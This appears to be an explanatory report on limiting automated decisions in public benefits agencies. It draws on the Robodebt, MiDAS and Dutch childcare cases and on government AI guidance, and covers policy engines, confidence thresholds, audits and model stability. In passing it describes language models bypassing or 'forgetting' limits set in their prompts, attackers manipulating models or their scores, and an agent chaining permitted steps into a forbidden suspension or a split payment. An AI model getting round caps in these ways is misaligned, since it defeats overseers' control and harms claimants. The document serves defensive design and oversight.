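Manual work also has risks, since officials can be slow, biased or corrupt, and replacing a good model with them may produce more errors. Suppose the agency's officials would get 5% of cases wrong without the model. They would make 500 wrong decisions a month, while the fully automatic system would make 200 in a normal month and 600 in a month with the half-month attack described above. On these figures, full automation produces fewer errors overall unless such attacks occur in more than three months out of four.

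This is a strong argument against abandoning the model but a weaker one against a cap, because under a cap officials still see the model's proposal and can concentrate on whether it is right. They will reject some correct proposals, so the cap will cause some errors even in months without an attack. But the comparison treats all errors as equal. Officials' ordinary mistakes are spread across many claimants, whereas an attacker chooses errors that are useful to him, such as large payments to people who do not exist.

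Corrupting a fully automatic model can also affect more cases than bribing an official. If 20 officials share the work equally, a fraudster who bribes one of them can influence 500 cases a month, while someone who controls the model can influence all 10,000. On the other hand, bribery requires no technical skill, and the official under a cap has the final word. The agency would be safer if unusual payments needed the agreement of both the model and an official, because the fraudster would then have to corrupt both. The agency can also test a model for bias by changing one detail in a file and having the model score it again, which is much harder to do with a person. Such tests are a good reason to keep using the model, whoever makes the final decision.

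In cyber defence, waiting for a person to act can also be a security risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) warns that attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster, leaving defenders less time to respond. Relying heavily on manual work also makes it harder for security teams to investigate every possible threat. The guidance recommends AI that can carry out several prepared responses at once, while people keep control of high-impact decisions.

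Suppose someone uses a stolen password at night to copy 1,000 claimants' files an hour from an agency's database. If the security system has to wait two hours for an official to answer the phone and approve blocking the account, the attacker gets 2,000 more files. If the system blocks the account immediately and the alarm turns out to be false, one employee cannot work until the morning. In this case, requiring approval does more harm than the mistake it is meant to prevent.

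The Directorate therefore accepts some automatic action, but only if it is "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Blocking one account meets these conditions, but shutting down the whole payment system the night before payday does not, and an attacker might deliberately trick a defensive system into doing it. In the same guidance, the Directorate recommends human approval of any action that changes a system's state, which, read literally, would include blocking an account. The two recommendations are compatible only if a person's approval of a rule in advance counts as approval of each use.

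After the OpenAI incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again described agents as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, and again advised organisations to increase agents' autonomy only as confidence and safety checks improve. The need to avoid delay therefore justifies automatic action where waiting is harmful and a mistake is easy to undo, but it does not justify giving the same freedom to every system that a security team or benefits office runs.

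Delay does harm in benefit cases too. If the agency sends 80% of its cases to officials and each takes ten minutes, it needs about 1,333 hours of work a month, or roughly nine officials working 150 hours each. With only four, the queue would grow by 4,400 cases a month. Officials under that pressure may also start approving proposals without reading them, which would remove the benefit of the cap.

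A delay can harm the treasury or the claimant, depending on the decision. If a proposed suspension waits two days for an official, the claimant keeps her rent support in the meantime, and at worst the treasury has to recover the money. But someone with no income may lose her home while waiting two months for a decision on a new application. The agency therefore has a better reason to automate approvals than suspensions, even though automating approvals could help fraudsters. It could limit that risk by automatically approving only small, temporary payments and leaving the rest to an official.

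## What happened when governments automated sensitive decisions?

In the 2010s, Australia, the US state of Michigan and the Netherlands used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Each government wrongly demanded money from at least tens of thousands of people, even though nobody had attacked the systems. Inquiries and courts have since examined all three schemes, so there is good evidence on whether a cap, monitoring or a compulsory human decision would have prevented the harm.

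### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business, and compared the income people had reported with tax office data (The New Daily, 2023). Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered a whole year, so the scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

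Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if she hid A$13,000. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains in The Conversation that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time hours.

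Robodebt used a simple averaging rule that an official could have worked out on paper. It was not trained on past cases.

Under Robodebt, nobody checked when a person had earned her income before claiming that she owed a debt. The royal commission's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), calls averaging income without other evidence a "patently unreliable" way to determine entitlement. Recipients who were sent a letter had to correct the figures themselves. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some could not reply because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

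Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people and recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Estimates of the total number of people affected go as high as about 450,000. An error rate is hard to define because averaged income alone was not a valid basis for any debt, even if the person had been overpaid. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

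According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. Tribunal members had also rejected income averaging in many individual cases. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

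Compensation has taken even longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports payments of about A$112 million in 2022, in addition to the refunded and cancelled debts. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, which about 125,000 people will share, an average of A$3,800 each, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The law firm running the payments expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and, from mid-2028, to start paying those who chose an individual assessment. The judge thanked two women for their part in the litigation. Both had lost sons to suicide after the government sent the men robodebt notices.

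### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide that people had committed fraud. MiDAS used logic trees, which are programmed chains of questions and answers. It could find a claimant guilty of fraud if she did not return a questionnaire or if she gave certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

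The agency deliberately removed staff from the decision process. Its specification required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The older system had required human discretion and given claimants specific facts about the accusation. The agency also spread wages over time, much as Robodebt did. A claimant who worked in January and lost her job in February could appear to be earning wages in March while claiming benefits.

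Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency issued automatic fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It later reviewed 62,784 fraud cases in which the claimant had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong. The better-known error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017).

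These rates measure only mistaken findings of fraud. In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received benefits she was not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. She might still have owed some money back, but not the penalties for fraud.

The difference between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but they may not have halved the errors, because they saw a different set of cases. They also worked with the same faulty wage figures. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to averaging wages over a quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

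Grant Bauserman's case, described in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), shows that a prompt appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it accepted that he had been eligible all along and declared its earlier decisions void. It later returned his money.

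One of the agency's lawyers testified that he had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud. The director eventually switched off the automatic findings after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make such decisions, but she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

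Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million in 2017. A court approved a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024, but it covers only about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people accused (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A court had limited the group to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Many of those who sued had lost their homes or had wages withheld. The agency's supervisors did not have to pay damages themselves, because a federal appeals court found in 2023 that the procedures had not violated any clearly established law.

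### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

NL Times (2020) reported that from 2012 the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of childcare costs. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) says the authority used a risk model to help choose whom to investigate, and that dual nationality counted as a risk factor. Parents lost their benefits without being told why and then had to repay what they had already received.

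DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the authority ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. As they fell behind, their debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two daughters were taken into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families in total, although that figure does not show how many would have been removed anyway.

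In the Netherlands, people were still involved in the process, since officials pursued the parents and courts could hear their appeals. But officials and judges who faithfully applied a harsh rule did not protect the parents from it. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry found that the tax authority had acted unlawfully and that the courts had offered no protection (NL Times, 2024). The inquiry's report, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, traces much of the misery to wrong choices in making and applying the law.

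By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 of them (63%) as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). That percentage is not an error rate for the original decisions, because it leaves out everyone who never applied. The government had paid at least €30,000 each to 43,301 parents, and the average award was about €40,400.

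These main payments made up just over €1.7 billion of the roughly €6.9 billion that the recovery operation had cost, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch parliament. The operation also includes debt relief, support for families and payments for further losses. It has been slow. Courts have ordered the recovery agency to meet 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them.

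### Rules that apply only to AI

Robodebt used averages and MiDAS used logic trees. Neither came from a trained model, so neither scheme contained an AI subsystem. A handbook that limits only AI subsystems would have allowed both to run without any officials. Such a rule could also encourage an agency to replace a carefully tested model with a crude formula, because the formula would need fewer checks. The Dutch risk model is closer to the usual idea of AI, but it helped choose whom to investigate, and the demands for full repayment came from rules the authority applied afterwards.

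Whether AI rules apply to a government calculation should depend on how the decision affects the person. Agencies use software for nearly everything, so covering every calculation would be excessive. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guidance ties scrutiny to possible harm and defines automated systems broadly enough to include both a payment formula and machine learning, so it would clearly cover Robodebt.

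Robodebt lasted more than four years even though its method, an averaging rule, could be explained in one sentence. Trained models are harder to interpret, but even a clear explanation is of little use if officials ignore it.

There is less official evidence about trained models. The 2025 Austrian employment case provides no error rate from normal operation and no compensation to compare, because the judges could examine only a pilot. The Austrian offices recorded how often staff corrected the system. A similar record could have been misleading in Michigan, because investigators who averaged wages the same way the computer did would often have agreed with it.

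The value of British public-sector AI contracts grew by more than 800% between 2018 and 2025, according to Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group. He argues that government AI systems do not currently face meaningful scrutiny, and proposes regular audits and compulsory incident reporting. Without such reports, the public may learn of a faulty model only after enough people have been harmed to bring a lawsuit.

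### Would the three controls have worked?

| Scheme | Cap on authority | Monitoring | Compulsory human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Would have stopped automatic debts, but not averaged debts that officials approved | Would have exposed the fault if staff had compared debts with payslips | Useful only if officials had to obtain evidence |
| MiDAS | Would have stopped the 40,195 findings made by computer alone | Would have exposed the fault almost at once | Fewer false findings, but probably still thousands |
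| Dutch childcare benefits | Little effect on demands that officials already made | Could have shown whom the model selected | Already present in form |

A cap would have helped most in Michigan. If investigators had handled all 40,195 of the computer's cases and had still been wrong 44% of the time, they would have made about 17,700 false findings instead of 34,200. This estimate is rough, because the cases they actually saw may have been easier or harder, but it suggests that a cap would have prevented about half of the false findings.

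In Australia, the value of a human decision would have depended on how long officials spent on each one. If they had spent ten minutes per person confirming the arithmetic, approving the debts of 400,000 people would have taken about 67,000 hours, or 37 years of work at 1,800 hours a year. A small team could have done that over the life of the scheme, but it would have prevented almost nothing. If officials had instead spent three hours per person obtaining and reading payslips, the task would have taken about 670 years of work. A rule that merely requires "a human decision" allows the agency to choose the ten-minute check.

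Monitoring would have revealed the errors with little work, provided that it checked decisions against the facts. If 85% of MiDAS's automatic findings were wrong, a random sample of only ten would have had a 99.9% chance of containing at least five errors. A check for drift would have found nothing, because averaging always gave the same answer to the same input and was equally wrong from start to finish.

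Good monitoring alone would not have stopped Robodebt. The government kept the scheme running after public criticism and adverse tribunal decisions. An agency therefore needs a rule that stops the system when a check fails, or at least someone outside the programme with the power to stop it.

### Harms that none of the controls would stop

All three controls concern how an agency applies a rule, so they do little if the rule itself is unlawful. An official instructed to treat an average as proof of a debt will approve the debt, and a monitoring team using the same instructions will mark her decision as correct. The remedy is a legal check before the system starts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to identify their legal authority both for the decision and for automating it.

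Reversing the burden of proof does similar damage. Suppose the invented agency sends a questionnaire to 1,000 claimants and treats silence as fraud. If 100 of the questionnaires never arrive, it will accuse those 100 people whether or not they committed fraud, even if the software, the supervisor and the official who signs each finding all follow their instructions. Something like this happened to Teddy Broe, another of the Michigan claimants. Michigan's agency sent its messages to an online account that he had stopped using when his benefits ended, and by the time he appealed, it had assessed more than $8,000 against him.

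All three controls also fail to stop penalties that are out of proportion to the mistake. If a Dutch parent really had filled in a form incorrectly, a reviewer who checked only for errors would confirm the finding, and the family would still lose its income. To protect such a parent, the law has to limit what an agency may demand for a small mistake.

Bauserman lost his tax refund for a simpler reason. The agency collected money while he was still disputing the debt. If it had waited for the result of his protest, the wrong finding would have caused him worry and paperwork, but he would not have lost the refund in the meantime. An agency can adopt a rule of waiting whether a person or a computer made the original decision.

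Finally, agencies need a way to correct an error for everyone it affects. Australian tribunals could overturn averaged debts only one at a time, while the scheme produced them in bulk. In its guidance, the Ombudsman asks agencies to have a way to measure how far an automated error has spread and to correct it without waiting for complaints. At the invented agency, staff would respond to one successful appeal over a misread payroll field by searching all 10,000 of the month's cases for the same mistake.

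### Routine decisions with better results

Inquiries and lawsuits focus on failures, so they are poor evidence of how often automation works. Many routine calculations, such as a payment rate set by a formula in legislation, have one right answer that an official can check. The Michigan agency was still using MiDAS in 2022, seven years after it stopped the automatic fraud findings, although it was planning changes and has since ordered a replacement. This shows that an agency can remove one dangerous function from a system without abandoning the rest, though it does not prove that MiDAS did its other work accurately.

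The efforts to compensate victims provide better evidence for simple, standardised decisions. The Dutch government gave applicants a quick first check, and those who passed could receive €30,000 without waiting for a full assessment. Officials examined the cases of those who failed in more detail and identified 14,805 victims whom the first check had missed, about a third of all those recognised.

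It is sensible to let a quick first check, by a person or a program, approve applications and to send those it refuses to a person with more time and information. However, a flat payment can exceed what someone lost, and the minister gave no figure when members of parliament asked how often this had happened. The arrangement also depends on applicants continuing after a refusal. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after the first check turned them down, and some of them may have been victims too.

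Australia's cancellation of averaged debts was even simpler, because one rule reduced them all to zero and officials did not have to reinvestigate each person's earnings. The 2026 settlement lets each claimant choose between a quicker fixed payment and a slower individual assessment, which may suit those with unusual losses.

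## How is a cap on automatic decisions built into a system?

Michigan's agency removed automatic fraud findings from MiDAS only after the harm was done, but an agency can set such limits before a system starts. To do so, it lists everything the AI subsystem could trigger, decides which outcomes need a human decision, and enforces those requirements with software that the model cannot change.

### Listing and grading the actions

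Other parts of the system turn the model's output into actions, so the invented agency has to trace each output until it reaches a claimant or a bank account. Even a request for a missing payslip can lead to a suspension if another rule stops payments when nobody replies within 14 days.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, suggests a similar inventory in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the OCC's new term for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may record what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, what actions it could take, and when a person may need to review or suspend it. The framework sets no enforceable requirements.

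The agency then grades each action by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and how many people it would affect. The grade determines how much the system may do alone.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | People affected | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing document, with no penalty for silence | Some extra paperwork | Yes | One | Automatic |
| Continue an existing payment | The treasury loses a month's money | Usually | One | Automatic, with later sampling |
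| Suspend a payment | Rent arrears, perhaps a lost home | The payment, but not the tenancy | One household | Human approval |
| Send a large back payment to a new bank account | A large loss if the claim is fraudulent | Rarely | One | Two-person approval |
| Recalculate every claim after a change in the law | Wrong payments everywhere | Slowly | Thousands | Two-person approval |
| Change the limits or delete log entries | Nobody can trust later decisions | Perhaps not | Everyone | Forbidden |

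An action can be harder to reverse than it seems. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) points out in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that a change may be hard to undo once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract. The number of people affected by a single action can also understate its total effect, because a model may repeat the action thousands of times before anyone notices.

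The OCC suggests that banks classify uses of AI by their potential consequences, by how much autonomy the bank gives the system, and by the degree of human oversight. Counting oversight in the grade can lead to circular reasoning. If the agency gives suspensions a low grade because an official approves them, and then drops the approval because the grade is low, the claimant loses the protection that justified the grade. It is safer to grade each action as if nobody would check it.

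IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, set limits on an AI agent that replaced its IT ticketing system. Dayos scored each type of ticket by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

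IMDA gives no error rates for the agent, so the case shows how Dayos sorted its work but not how well the sorting worked. The boundaries between the groups also need to be defined carefully. Dayos puts access requests in the automatic group and permission changes in the forbidden one, but giving someone access often means changing a permission.

### Published scales of autonomy

Several governments have published scales of how independently an AI system works. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation included a six-level matrix in its 2026 recommendations on AI assistants and agents, *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів*. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the invented agency.

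| Level | What the system does | What a person does | At the invented agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or simple calculation | Everything | An official compares the payroll record with the file |
| I | Suggests and drafts | Chooses, edits and sends | The system drafts a letter |
| II | Carries out narrow tasks | Approves almost every result | The model proposes a suspension and an official decides |
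| III | Acts within set policies | Monitors, can veto, and approves irreversible actions | The system requests documents and sorts claims by itself |
| IV | Plans and carries out long tasks within a defined area | Approves irreversible or risky actions | An agent gathers evidence for days, then proposes a decision |
| V | Starts and finishes actions without confirmation | Reads reports afterwards | The system suspends payments overnight |

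The Ukrainian ministry calls the scale indicative, and its labels are confusing. The ministry labels level III "human on the loop" and level IV "human in the loop", but elsewhere describes supervision at level IV as human on the loop. Its glossary defines a human in the loop as someone who can intervene, which is a weaker requirement than human approval. An agency that buys a "level IV" system should therefore specify in the contract which actions need approval.

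For areas such as the civil service and the courts, the ministry advises a stricter limit, under which AI should not by itself make decisions that have financial consequences, could violate other people's rights, or lack a direct basis in relevant legislation. Read literally, this would stop the invented agency from automating grants as well as suspensions, because both involve public money.

A single scale also combines two properties that IMDA separates. *Action-space* is the range of things an agent can do with its tools and permissions. *Autonomy* is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. An agent that plans its own enquiries but can only write a proposal has a lot of autonomy but a small action-space. Robodebt's fixed formula had almost no autonomy but a very large action-space.

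A cap on authority limits the actions a system can take. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

### Enforcing the cap outside the model

After incidents like Anthropic's, an agency cannot rely on written instructions to stop a language model from suspending payments. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through system-level controls where possible, because a model may bypass or "forget" limits in its prompt.

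At the invented agency, enforcement could work as follows:

1. The model has its own account, which can read claims and write proposals but cannot send anything to the payment system.
2. A separate program, called a *policy engine*, reads each proposal and looks up the grade of the action. It takes the amount and the bank account from the agency's database, so a manipulated model cannot describe a large payment as a small one.
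3. The policy engine sends permitted actions to the payment system and puts the others in an official's queue.
4. The payment system accepts a suspension only if an official has approved it under her own login. A large back payment needs two officials with separate logins.
5. The grades and limits are in a file that the model's account cannot change and that no employee can change alone.

The policy engine should be simple enough for staff to read and test. It only needs to check whether the action is allowed, not understand the case. If it used a second language model to interpret the rules, an attacker might be able to deceive both models with the same text.

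For the most autonomous systems, the Ukrainian ministry recommends giving each agent a separate identity and temporary digital keys that the owner can revoke immediately. It also advises against dangerous combinations of rights, such as letting an agent with access to budgets change security settings. At the invented agency, separating these rights would stop an agent from approving a payment and then raising the limit that should have blocked it.

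The Western Australian Government's *ADR 011* (2025), a proposed decision record, goes further. It would require a person to explicitly approve every AI decision and would cut AI tools off from internal databases, sensitive data and privileged accounts. A hijacked tool could then do little damage. But staff at the invented agency would have to copy claims into an isolated system and transfer the results back, and an official would have to approve even a request for a missing payslip. The extra work would soon give staff a reason to ask for exceptions.

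Whatever the design, the agency should test whether the limits work. IMDA suggests attempting disallowed actions before deployment. For example, a tester could log in with the model's account and try to suspend a fictitious claimant's payments. If the payment system processes the suspension, it is not enforcing the cap.

### Logs and fallback

The log should let someone reconstruct a decision months later. For the woman whose rent support the agency may suspend, it would contain the payroll record, the model version, the score of 0.91, the limits in force that day, and the official's decision and reasons. The Ukrainian ministry recommends keeping two logs, a technical log of what the system did and an audit log of what people approved or rejected and why. For the most autonomous systems, it also says the agent must not be able to change the log.

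These records contain sensitive information, so the ministry also recommends limits on access and storage. For example, an agency that kept every claimant's medical letters in its logs for ten years to make its decisions traceable would create a new target for attackers.

*Fallback mode* needs the same preparation. Besides a full shutdown, the ministry lists reducing spending limits, slowing the system, blocking individual tools and switching to a safe mode. The invented agency could stop automatic grants but let the model continue to sort claims. It should decide beforehand what triggers each step, who may order it, and what evidence staff need before they turn the system back on.

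Falling back to human review also requires enough officials. If the agency has five officials who each work 150 hours a month, they can handle 4,500 cases at ten minutes each, which covers the 4,000 they normally receive. Without the model, they would receive all 10,000, and the backlog would grow by at least 5,500 a month. The agency therefore needs a default rule for cases that nobody has reviewed yet. Continuing existing payments and giving priority to new applicants without income would protect claimants best, although the treasury would temporarily pay some people who no longer qualify.

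Officials who have spent years only confirming a model's proposals may also find manual work difficult. The Ukrainian ministry warns that organisations can gradually lose the skills they would need to return to it. A regular day without the model would preserve some of those skills and show how long a case takes to handle manually.

### Limits by outcome, value and volume

A cap by outcome treats favourable and unfavourable decisions differently. The invented agency could grant and continue payments automatically but send every refusal and suspension to an official. The policy engine needs a careful definition of refusal. If a claimant is entitled to €600 a month and the model awards her €100, the system records a grant even though she has lost most of what she is owed. Any award below the amount claimed should therefore go to an official, and so should any claim that has waited too long.

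A cap on the value of each automatic decision limits the loss from one mistake. The Ukrainian ministry gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 500 hryvnia by itself but needs an authorised person to confirm anything above that. Such a cap is easy to enforce, but it measures harm to the payer. A missing €200 may be disastrous for a tenant even if it is trivial to the treasury, so the agency should not use a value cap to decide which suspensions are minor.

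A volume cap limits how many actions the system can take in a given period. An agency that automates 6,000 cases a month, or about 300 each working day, might set the limit at 400 a day. If a faulty data feed made the model approve 5,000 claims overnight, the policy engine would let 400 through and hold the other 4,600, and staff would find out in the morning. The 400 approvals could still be wrong, and the cap would not catch a fraudster who stays below it. It would also delay payments to people who are entitled to them in a month with unusually many genuine claims.

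The agency can combine these limits. For example, a claim might go through automatically only if it is granted in full, costs less than €1,000 and falls within the day's quota. None of these conditions depends on the model's confidence.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's *confidence* is the probability it gives to its own answer. The woman's score of 0.91 means a confidence of 91%, but a score of 0.02 means 98%, because the model's answer is then that the claimant qualifies. Under a confidence cap, the agency automates only cases where the confidence exceeds a threshold.

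The Ukrainian ministry describes thresholds of this kind. The system acts automatically in low-risk situations if its confidence exceeds 98%. Between 80% and 98%, a person decides whether to approve the action. Below 80%, the system rejects the action and hands control back to a person. The woman's case would go to an official for approval. A suspension should go to an official even at 99% confidence, because losing a home is not a low-risk outcome.

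These percentages are useful only if the model is *calibrated*, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. In mathematical terms, for every confidence level c:

**P(the answer is right | confidence = c) = c**

A calibrated model makes about 10 errors in 1,000 cases to which it assigns 99% confidence. If officials check those cases and find 50 errors, the model is overconfident, because it was right in only 95% of them. Staff can test calibration by grouping past cases by confidence, establishing the right answer in each, and comparing the model's confidence with the share it got right in each group.

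For a threshold to be useful, the model's confidence scores must be calibrated, and they must also separate cases the model usually gets right from those it often gets wrong. If the invented agency's model reported 98% confidence in every case and was right 98% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the agency could not use the scores to tell easy cases from hard ones.

Suppose they do, and the model assigns high confidence to 6,000 of the month's 10,000 cases. It gets 30 of those wrong (0.5%) and 170 of the other 4,000 wrong (4.25%). If the agency automates only the high-confidence cases, 30 wrong outcomes take effect automatically. Officials receive the other 4,000 cases, which take about 667 hours at ten minutes each.

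The agency could set the threshold elsewhere. The table divides the same 200 errors more finely, using further invented figures.

| Cases automated | Wrong automatic outcomes | Cases for officials | Officials' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 7,000 | 1,167 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 4,000 | 667 |
| 8,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Each step down the table saves fewer hours per error. Automating the first 3,000 cases saves 500 hours and lets through six errors, or 83 hours per error. The step from 6,000 to 8,000 saves 11 hours per error, and the last step saves only about two and a half. Someone accountable to the public should decide how many saved hours justify an error, because that can't be calculated from these figures.

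Officials will not catch every error they receive. If they caught half and made no new ones, automating nothing would leave 100 wrong decisions a month. Automating 6,000 cases would leave 115, of which 30 would be automatic errors and 85 would be errors that officials missed. The agency would save 1,000 hours but make 15 more wrong decisions. It could instead keep the same staff and spend 25 minutes on each of the 4,000 difficult cases. If the extra time helped officials catch 60% of the 170 errors instead of half, 98 wrong decisions would remain, two fewer than with no automation.

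This is the best argument for a confidence cap, but it depends on officials being able to use the time. An official who sees only a score will learn little more in 25 minutes than in ten. The Ukrainian ministry notes that an interface for checking an agent's complex work quickly and meaningfully often costs more than the agent.

The agency also has to consider the type of outcome, along with the model's confidence, when deciding which cases go to officials. If 300 of the 6,000 high-confidence cases are proposed suspensions, it should send those to officials too, so that no suspension takes effect on the model's output alone. This adds 50 hours of review a month, for a total of about 717.

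### How caps fail

A confidence cap depends on a number that the model produces. If new cases differ from those it learned from, a model can make more errors without becoming less confident, as the Ukrainian ministry warns. If the error rate among the 6,000 automated cases rises from 0.5% to 5%, the agency issues 300 wrong outcomes a month instead of 30. Officials do not notice, because those cases never reach them. An attacker who can manipulate the score can cause such errors deliberately.

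The agency therefore needs to check some of the cases it automates. If staff check a random sample of 200 of the 6,000, which takes about 33 hours, they can expect to find one error in a normal month and ten after such a change. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a tenfold increase, but staff would probably miss a doubling. Corrections from the officials' queue can't replace this check, because they come only from cases in which the model had low confidence.

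Several small permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden decision. An agent that may spend 500 hryvnia without approval could pay out 2,000 in four instalments. The Ukrainian ministry recommends limits on the total cost of a series of operations and on the number of steps in a task (ten, for example). A step limit fails if the agent can start a new task, so the policy engine should add up all payments to the same claimant or bank account over a longer period.

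Value limits don't catch a series of steps that involve no money. Suppose an agent may not suspend anyone but may request documents, set deadlines and mark files as incomplete. It asks the woman for a payslip by tomorrow and marks her file incomplete the day after, and an old rule then stops her payments. Every step is permitted, and no official decides to suspend her. Michigan's agency harmed people in a similar way when it treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud. The policy engine has to require approval whenever a payment is about to stop, whichever program or rule stops it.

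People can weaken a cap without changing the software. When claims pile up, a manager may lower the confidence threshold so that the system automates 8,000 cases instead of 6,000. This saves 333 hours a month and adds 30 wrong automatic outcomes. The backlog shrinks at once, while the errors appear slowly through appeals, so the change looks successful and nobody has much reason to restore the old threshold.

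Approval rules may not cover such changes. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs many British benefits, requires a governance board to approve any significant change to how staff use an approved AI tool. DWP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* gives the example of a tool that starts to use personal data. A manager could argue that lowering a threshold does not change how staff use the tool. The invented agency should therefore name thresholds and value limits in its rules, and make temporary changes expire automatically.

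Exceptions can become routine in the same way. DWP allows staff to request an exception to its security policies if they can make a business case, which is reasonable because no rule can cover every emergency. Suppose the invented agency lets managers skip human approval in urgent cases, and by the summer they are skipping it in a tenth of the 4,000 cases meant for officials. The model now decides 400 difficult cases a month by itself and gets about 17 wrong. Each exception may have had a good reason, so the agency also needs to limit their total number.

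### Evidence for an auditor

An auditor could start with the payment system and check that a named official approved each suspension before the payment stopped. If 500 payments stopped in a month and the log contains only 480 approvals, something can suspend payments without approval. An auditor who started with the AI subsystem's own log would miss any suspension that wasn't recorded there.

The auditor would then ask for the list of actions and their grades, and compare it with the permissions the model's account has. The two may differ because, for example, an engineer gave the account extra access two years earlier to fix a fault. The WA Government proposal includes regular audits of AI tools' permissions for this reason. The auditor should also try some of the forbidden actions again herself, since a successful test from before the launch is weak evidence about the current system.

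She needs a dated history of every change to the thresholds, including who approved it, the reason and the expected number of additional errors. She would compare those expectations with the results of random checks on automated cases. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC's approach, monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm.

Approval records can show whether officials spend any real time reviewing cases. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the system and how quickly they respond. If officials approved 4,000 cases in a median time of 20 seconds each, they probably spent closer to 22 hours on them than the 667 hours the agency had planned. An auditor would want those figures for each official and each type of case, because an average can hide one person who approves everything.

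Finally, she would ask when the agency last used its fallback mode. A written plan shows that somebody considered the problem, but the results of a practice day show how many claims officials completed without the model and whether people who depended on their payments received them on time.

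## How is the stability of a neural network monitored?

An agency sets a cap based on how the model behaved in testing. If the model or its cases change afterwards, the same cap lets through more errors. *Neural-network stability* is how well a model keeps giving correct and consistent outputs when inputs vary, time passes or someone tries to manipulate it. It covers four properties, and each needs its own test.

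| What should stay the same | Test | A fault staff would find | A fault they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's files | Compare cryptographic hashes | An intruder has edited the model | The tax office has changed its payroll records |
| Answers to repeated or slightly altered inputs | Robustness tests | A misspelt employer's name changes the result | The model is always wrong about people with two jobs |
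| The mix of inputs and outputs | Drift statistics | Twice as many claimants score above 0.8 | A fraudster gets 20 claims approved |
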